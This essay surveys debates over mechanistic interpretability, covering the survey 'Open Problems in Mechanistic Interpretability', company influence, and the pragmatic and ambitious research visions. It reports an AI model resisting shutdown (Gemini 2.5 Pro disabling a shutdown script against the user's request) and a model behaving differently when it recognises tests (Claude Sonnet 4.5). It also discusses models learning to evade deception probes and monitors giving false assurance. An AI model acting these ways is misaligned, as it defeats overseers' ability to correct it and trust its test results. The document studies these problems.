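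The House of Lords committee doesn't seem to have believed the claim. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), it still described how models reach their answers as a "black box", because it isn't always possible to trace how an input leads to an output. It gave this as one reason it was unclear how soon anyone should use language models in critical national infrastructure. The committee expected some progress on interpretability within three years, but treated it as a subject of research rather than a solved problem. It took more interest in the firm's views on competition, and quoted the firm's warning against a "government-protected cartel" of large AI companies.

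The firm has since supported a better argument for openness, one that doesn't depend on interpretability being solved. In 2026, it signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that NVIDIA published and that Hugging Face and IBM also signed. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the letter argues that open weights let a broad community examine models' behaviour, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. Open weights have also made much of the field's research possible, including most of the tests of sparse autoencoders on Gemma and Llama.

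### Company influence and false assurance

In May 2024, Stephen Casper, who later co-wrote the survey, argued in *EIS XIII* that the way Anthropic presented its interpretability research seemed to have contributed to the venture capital firm's black-box claim. He was responding to Anthropic's new paper on sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet. He called its experiments brilliant but criticised general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He was starting to wonder whether "safety washing" (using safety research mainly to improve a company's image) explained the team's work better than practical safety did.

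Commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to be done, and that the firm was responsible for its own false statement. Casper accepted that these points were basically fair but still thought broad claims of success helped create the misconception. No evidence shows which research the firm had in mind. Anthropic's best-known result at the time of the letter to Biden was about a small one-layer transformer, so anyone who had read more than the headline would have known that it didn't settle the matter for large models.

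Casper's stronger complaint was about evidence. Before the paper came out, he had listed ten things it might achieve and given each a probability. In his view, it achieved three of them, all of which he had considered likely. It didn't show that autoencoders could find and remove a harmful behaviour as well as competing methods. Casper scored the paper by subtracting the number of achievements he had expected, which was the sum of his probabilities, from the number it made. The result was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. This shortfall is modest, and the more serious problem is which achievements were missing. The later comparisons with probes and prompts largely supported his complaint.

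The survey's warning about company research teams applies to the whole field. These teams are influential partly because they have access to the best models and the computing power to study them. They can also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company tries a method on 40 behaviours, explains ten and publishes the best three. Even if all three explanations were correct, readers would greatly overestimate how often the method works. Anthropic reduced this problem in its work on attribution graphs by voluntarily publishing its rough success rate.

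A company may profit from the model its researchers are studying, which creates a financial conflict of interest. Evidence that the model is safe can help the company sell it or argue against regulation, while evidence of hidden misbehaviour can delay a release. Interpretability start-ups also have a reason to exaggerate, because they need customers and investors. The conflict doesn't make their findings wrong. Google DeepMind published its evidence against sparse autoencoders after investing heavily in them, and company researchers helped write the survey that raised these concerns. But outsiders need the models, data and code to check a favourable result, and for the most advanced models they usually have only what the company publishes.

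Governments can also have trouble checking such results. The House of Lords committee warned that officials without technical knowledge might rely on a few private experts, which could lead to rules that favour those experts' employers. It noted reports that large technology companies were funding the salaries of congressional staff who worked on AI policy. The committee wanted stronger safeguards against such influence in the UK's technology department and its AI Safety Institute. An institute with its own interpretability researchers can test a company's claims, as the UK institute's work on lie detectors shows.

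Even an honestly reported result can do harm if people trust it too much, a problem Sharkey and colleagues call false assurance. Suppose a company's ordinary checks stop 80 of every 100 dangerous actions, and a new probe catches half of the remaining 20, so ten get through. If the company is so impressed by the probe that it drops the ordinary checks, and the probe catches half of all the dangerous actions, 50 get through, compared with 20 before the probe was added. The risk is greatest for methods that produce fluent explanations, since a regulator may find a readable paragraph about a model's intentions more persuasive than an error rate.

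### Research funding in the United States

When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, interpretability researchers contradicted what Andreessen Horowitz had told Biden. The Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, submitted by researchers including Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, stated that "AI systems are black boxes" and that this prevented people from building many ambitious applications. Its heading described interpretability as the key to American leadership in AI. David Bau, who runs the lab, co-wrote the survey.

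The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, made a similar case in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. It cited the survey and borrowed the comparison with an MRI scan from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It argued that unreliable AI systems would limit adoption in high-stakes settings and so threaten the administration's national security goals. Researchers who ask for funding have an interest in describing the problem as both unsolved and solvable, and there is much better support for the claim that it is unsolved.

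The administration accepted the first half. It wrote in the Action Plan, published in July 2025, that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It presented this mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and priority for these subjects in the government's next research strategy. These recommendations were for federal agencies and gave AI companies no new duty to explain their models or let outsiders examine them.

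## The dispute over what the field should aim for

Funders of interpretability research have to decide whether it should produce a science of how neural networks work or tools that make AI systems safer and more useful. Sharkey and colleagues describe both aims and treat the lack of "paradigmatic clarity" as one of the field's problems. They define understanding in a way that reduces the conflict, judging an explanation by whether someone can use it to predict or control a network. But a research group with one year and a limited budget still has to choose between trying to explain every part of a small model and building a monitor for a large model that it only partly understands.

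The aims also differ in how much of a model researchers have to understand. The journal version of "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" concedes that complete reverse engineering may be impossible. That would matter much more to someone who wants a guarantee of safety than to someone who wants a warning system.

Krishnan's objection is more basic, because it questions whether interpretability should be the goal at all. A hospital whose model often misdiagnoses skin conditions in patients with dark skin could get better results by collecting more photographs of dark skin or sending uncertain cases to a doctor than by comparing ways to explain the model. Sharkey and colleagues accept enough of this argument to ask for comparisons with methods that don't involve interpretability.

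Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability reconciles the two aims by recommending work on scientific explanations and practical tools at the same time. This makes sense because practical tests can expose false explanations, and better explanations can suggest new tools. But the recommendation doesn't settle how to divide people and money between the two, or when to give up on an approach. A team can still defend a failed tool as science, or justify never testing its explanations by saying that useful tools will come later.

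Two of the survey's authors soon took different positions in public. Lee Sharkey argued that the field needed new foundations, while Neel Nanda wanted more researchers to work on practical safety problems, using whatever methods worked.

### How much of a model anyone can hope to understand

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was the most prominent optimist. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), he called for an "MRI for AI", a check-up that would probably find most of a model's serious faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to correct what they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses scans to follow a treatment.

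Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, so the scan might come too late. Anthropic therefore aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei urged other companies to spend more on interpretability and governments to make developers disclose how they used it in safety testing. He also argued that chip export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up.

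Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the company had found at most about 3 per cent of them. He also admitted that there was still a gap between theory and practical value, and that someone with a full list of a model's concepts and circuits wouldn't know from that alone how to make the model safer.

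Amodei wasn't neutral, since he wanted Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability and had long supported the export controls. By late 2026, Anthropic regularly used models' internals in its audits. However, lie detectors still failed on some hidden goals, and methods that put activations into words still produced made-up details. Anthropic would need a large improvement to meet its target.

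In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that people should plan on the assumption that the programme would fail. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had criticised the field for years. The essay compares AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. In such systems, many weak interactions produce the overall behaviour, so studying the smallest parts may reveal little about it.

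A second argument concerns size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if such a short explanation captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They accept that researchers can summarise a model's main features, but say the summary will leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

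This argument is strong against a short explanation of a whole model, but weaker against explanations of particular behaviours. A short and accurate explanation is sometimes possible, as with the modular-addition network. But the argument about rare cases still applies to anyone who wants a guarantee, because an explanation of one behaviour can't rule out an exception somewhere else in the model.

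In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, answers the argument from complexity. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists haven't given up on living things. Experiments on networks are indeed much easier, since a researcher can read every activation and repeat a run exactly. But biologists have worked for centuries without a complete account of any animal, so the comparison gives more reason to try than to expect full success.

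Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, and their essay calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples also appear in the survey, such as the BERT neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the source of the text. They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task, but these components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

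Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism is too harsh, since Potts lists several discoveries that helped engineers improve models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of attention heads that continue repeated patterns led to better state space models. However, these examples mostly concern performance, and Hendrycks and Hiscott were writing about safety.

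They recommend representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks helped develop this approach, so he too was recommending his own research. Sharkey and colleagues count a similar approach, which they call concept-based interpretability, as part of the field, so some of the disagreement is about the name. Google's probes for detecting cyberattacks could count as a success for either side. But the top-down approach also has a mixed record, since simple steering vectors did much worse than prompts on AxBench.

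The newsletter version of the essay states that Google DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability, but the version published on AI Frontiers correctly limits this to sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's researchers had lost confidence in that one family of methods but still thought interpretability was worth pursuing.

### Whether the field needs better concepts first

The results may also have been disappointing because researchers have been looking for the wrong things. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* (2024) gives the example of a component that is more active when a system is warmer, but also when two separate gases mix. Heating and mixing both increase entropy, so a researcher who lacks that concept might call the component polysemantic even though it could be measuring a single quantity.

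People often describe mechanistic interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A paradigm is the set of concepts, methods and standards that a scientific community shares. In Kuhn's account, a new field starts without one. Once it has a paradigm, researchers use it to solve puzzles, but some results don't fit. If enough of these anomalies build up, researchers question their basic assumptions, and the field may adopt a new paradigm.

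In June 2025, Sharkey argued in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* that the field had a paradigm from the start, taken from computational neuroscience and early research on neural networks. Neuroscientists already thought that networks represent things and that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and they studied neurons by finding what activates them and by disabling parts of the brain. Sharkey sees this as a problem because the paradigm hasn't produced a huge amount of progress on brains either.

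Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves. From about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that individual neurons and the connections between them could have understandable roles. Polysemantic neurons were the anomaly that ended this wave. The second wave began in 2022 with the study of superposition and the use of sparse dictionaries to deal with it. It has since run into its own anomalies, including feature splitting and the lack of a satisfactory definition of a feature. Sharkey thought the field had entered a crisis, and that DeepMind's negative results on sparse autoencoders had finally brought it on.

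Sharkey suggested that parameter decomposition might lead to a third wave. The method treats mechanisms, rather than the usual features, as the basic units of a network, and defines a feature as any property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. For example, if a mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, whatever in the text activates it is a feature. This definition is clearer than the earlier ones if researchers can identify the mechanisms.

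Adam Shai, who works on related questions, replied that parameter decomposition didn't sound like a new paradigm. He replaced parameters with activations throughout part of Sharkey's argument and found that it read almost as well. Sharkey answered that he had explicitly not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave, and that it would naturally resemble the methods whose faults it was meant to fix. Another commenter questioned Sharkey's point that no mechanism can go missing if the components have to add up to the original weights. Researchers might explain many small components but not one large one, so the explanation could be incomplete even if the list of components was complete.

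Later results partly support Sharkey. Parameter decomposition has worked on a small language model, but its components still vary between runs, so it has reduced the anomalies without removing them.

The argument about paradigms also gives researchers little guidance. Shai asked what would follow if the field had a poor paradigm instead of none, and Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the question was very relevant to action. His advice to question the assumption that features are the basic units is more useful. He wrote the post while working at Goodfire, a start-up that depends on the field's success. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and says the company can build the tools for "intentionally designed systems".

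### Whether practical tasks should guide research

Nanda drew a different lesson from the same disappointments. In March 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues had distinguished two possible aims for interpretability. One was to discover the true concepts inside a model, though they were unsure that such concepts existed. The other was to understand a model imperfectly but well enough for a particular purpose, such as finding out whether it was only pretending to share its developers' goals.

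Marks responded that many people had been excited about sparse autoencoders because they hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's parts, and that they had good reason to be disappointed. He had long doubted that such a list would be much more useful than a vague, approximate picture. If interpretability was ever going to be useful, he thought, a vague picture should already be useful.

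Nanda also told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he no longer saw a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead".

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described how Nanda's team would work after giving up the goal of complete reverse engineering. The team would choose problems that mattered for the safety of very capable AI and try the simplest methods first, including ones that never look inside the model. The team says researchers should name a larger goal for each project, called a North Star, and a proxy task they can measure today to check their progress toward it.

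The team's main example was an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them. Lindsey's group made a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it from the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from zero to about 8 per cent. The larger goal is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so.

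This is a good case for the pragmatic approach because the result was useful even though nobody had a full explanation of the model. Years of work on sparse autoencoders hadn't produced anything better for the purpose than a simple vector. But if the vector also contained something related to bad behaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour behind the 8 per cent figure instead of revealing it. Nanda's team didn't think this had happened, but said researchers have to check for it, which requires some understanding of what the vector represents.

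In a second example, Nanda's team explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after the user had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The explanation predicted the effect of changing the prompt, so it meets the survey's standard of understanding in that respect. However, the method depends on the written reasoning leaving out nothing important.

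The Google DeepMind team thinks the next researcher choosing a project will probably do more good with a practical task. It describes ambitious work as one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to stop, so the field could accept this argument and still keep dozens of people on reverse engineering. The team's reasons include the chance that very powerful AI will arrive within two to five years, and also a general belief that researchers make faster progress with frequent feedback.

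Nanda's team thinks a network contains some legible structure, which determines the main features of the model's behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. The team is willing to ignore the tail or put limits on its effects. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to the ambitious programme applies here too, since a dangerous exception could be in the part that nobody studies. Hendrycks nevertheless thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, and said he had seen it coming.

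The strongest resistance came from people who valued basic science. In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that asking how a project will pay off within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. Ngo wanted more work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and whose success researchers could recognise before they had to rely on it.

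Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that they could substantially reduce the risk from AI. He also noted that Ngo was using "engineering" for a lot of work that most people would call science. Ngo accepted this second point, but still thought that safety would depend too much on luck without deeper principles.

Nanda's team had partly anticipated the objection. Its members agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but disagreed about how many. They expected the field to have too much curiosity-driven work anyway, because most researchers enjoy it. In its own exploratory projects, the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is promising, then looks for a task that would test what it has learned.

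The history of science doesn't settle this dispute. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and a fair comparison would have to include the many curious people whose ideas led nowhere. On the other side, two weeks is very short for a method such as parameter decomposition, which took over a year to move from toy networks to a small language model. The team itself allows longer for research with slow feedback.

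Lindsey, who also co-wrote the survey, takes a position in between. According to Nanda's team, he likes to explore an interesting behaviour with many tools until he understands it, and he finds an objective task useful as a final check but not as a guide during the work. Nanda's team presents the Sonnet 4.5 audit as a model of its own approach, although the audit came from Lindsey, who puts less weight on proxy tasks than the team does.

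A 2026 essay, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that the new approach could combine the disadvantages of both aims. Researchers can judge their work by whether they learned something about the model or by whether they improved a practical result. If they try to do both, they will tend to favor the practical result because it is easier to see. Their methods will then compete with simpler ones that don't require the extra work of dealing with a model's internals. Researchers will abandon work that teaches people something but performs worse than the simpler methods.

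The essay's main example is the natural language autoencoder. The essay argues that this method fails as an explanation because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that its invented details may make it fail as a safety tool too. The first criticism is well founded, but the second goes too far, because Anthropic has already used the method to help find faulty training data.

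Nanda's team partly answers the wider worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Examples include auditing games and predicting how a change to a prompt will affect a model's behaviour. This works for explanations that soon make testable predictions, but it offers less protection to research whose first practical use may be years away.

### Whether ambitious research can measure its own progress

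Four days into the debate about the pragmatic vision, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He was giving his own opinion, not OpenAI's. Gao, who had studied both sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse transformers, thought that fully understanding neural networks might be impossible but was worth attempting because the payoff would be large.

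He compares the two approaches to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer who adds print statements sees only the values they thought to print. With a debugger, they can pause the program and inspect everything, and they often discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Similarly, two explanations of a model's behaviour, such as honest cooperation and a plan to deceive its developers, might predict the same outputs in every test. With a detailed account of the mechanism, researchers could tell them apart.

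Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail on future models. A steering vector that happens to work on one model doesn't help them predict this. Understanding the method is an advantage only if explanations of small models carry over to large ones, and there is still little evidence on that.

Gao disagrees with Nanda's team most directly about feedback. The team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, while Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards understanding directly. For example, they can write an explanation of when a feature is active and use it to simulate the feature's activations. They can then replace the real activations with the simulated ones and check whether the model still performs as well. They can also test a circuit by changing everything it supposedly doesn't need.

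Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures. Gao takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve before it runs out of ways to measure progress. It also creates a bad incentive, since researchers who adopt harder tests will get less impressive results than those who use easy ones. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour. A sceptic could read the same zeros as evidence that the goal is out of reach, so it matters most whether scores on slightly easier tests keep rising.

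Gao offers one comparison to show that they are. The 2022 circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. His team's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, more than 200 times fewer, under a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness. But the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, whereas Gao's team trained new ones to be simple. Gao acknowledges this difference and guesses that the method could be extended to existing models.

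His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which he hopes researchers would learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Nanda's team thinks the field may not have the time this plan needs.

One commenter asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means being able to answer any question about a model immediately, it is impossible, because no one can hold that much detail in their head. If it means being able to work out the answer to any particular question, a person still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If a reasonably good argument is enough, the commenter didn't see why Gao called the work ambitious instead of pragmatic. The commenter still wanted such research to continue. Another reader, a mathematician, raised the possibility that researchers could explain a model's behaviour on each kind of input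 separately without finding a single explanation that covers them all.

A supporter of Gao's position gave a reason for it that Gao hadn't stressed. If a developer uses a deception probe as a training signal and adjusts the model until the probe no longer detects deception, the model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may have learned to represent deception in a way the probe can't detect. The more developers rely on a simple detector, the stronger the training pressure to get around it. Someone who understood the mechanism could correct the cause instead, and might be harder to fool, but nobody has shown that a detailed explanation of a large model would hold up under the same pressure.

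The experience with sparse autoencoders supports Nanda's team on the narrower point about feedback. For much of 2024, researchers got better at reconstructing activations without learning whether the method was useful, and they then learned more from a few practical tests. But Gao's measures are stricter than reconstruction error because they test whether an explanation is right, so they wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way.

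Posts that link to Gao's essay show some of the ambitious programme's later work. *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had interpreted, so full understanding is evidently difficult even for models millions of times smaller than a commercial one. A June 2026 post reports on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability.

The two camps are less hostile than the titles of their essays suggest. Nanda and Lindsey both commented on drafts of Gao's essay, and Lindsey also commented on drafts of the pragmatic vision. Both essays support a mixture of approaches, much as the survey did, so the dispute is over what the next researcher should work on and what should count as progress.

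### Responses to the survey itself

These essays mostly respond to one another and to experimental results. Fewer sources respond to the survey directly, and those that do tend to use it as a reference.

The clearest case is DeepMind's March 2025 post on sparse autoencoders. The reading notes *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* reproduce its list of faults, which includes weak activations that seem to have no clear meaning and latents that often stay off when they should be active. The list ends by referring readers to the survey's section on sparse dictionaries. Nanda and Arthur Conmy co-wrote both the survey and the post, so they were partly citing their own work.

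The reference doesn't show that the survey changed anyone's mind. Smith and colleagues said they cut back because practical tests had failed, both their own and other groups'. Nanda had helped write the survey, so his doubts may have influenced it as much as it influenced him. Sharkey's list of anomalies overlaps with the survey's criticism of sparse dictionaries, but he led the survey and was developing parameter decomposition at the same time. He said that DeepMind's post had brought on the crisis.

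Other writers have cited the survey for different purposes. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a philosophy paper about whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, lists it among existing critiques of the field's tools, alongside the two studies in which autoencoder probes did badly. The Federation of American Scientists cited it in an argument for more government support. The same unsolved problems can be a reason both to doubt the field's tools and to fund more research.

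The survey's influence on funding is harder to establish, because Schmidt Sciences' later call for proposals doesn't mention it. Schmidt Sciences limited that programme to deception, a kind of choice the survey had left to others by listing questions without ranking them. The programme's criteria are close to those of Nanda's team, but nothing in the call shows that Schmidt Sciences took them from the team or the survey.
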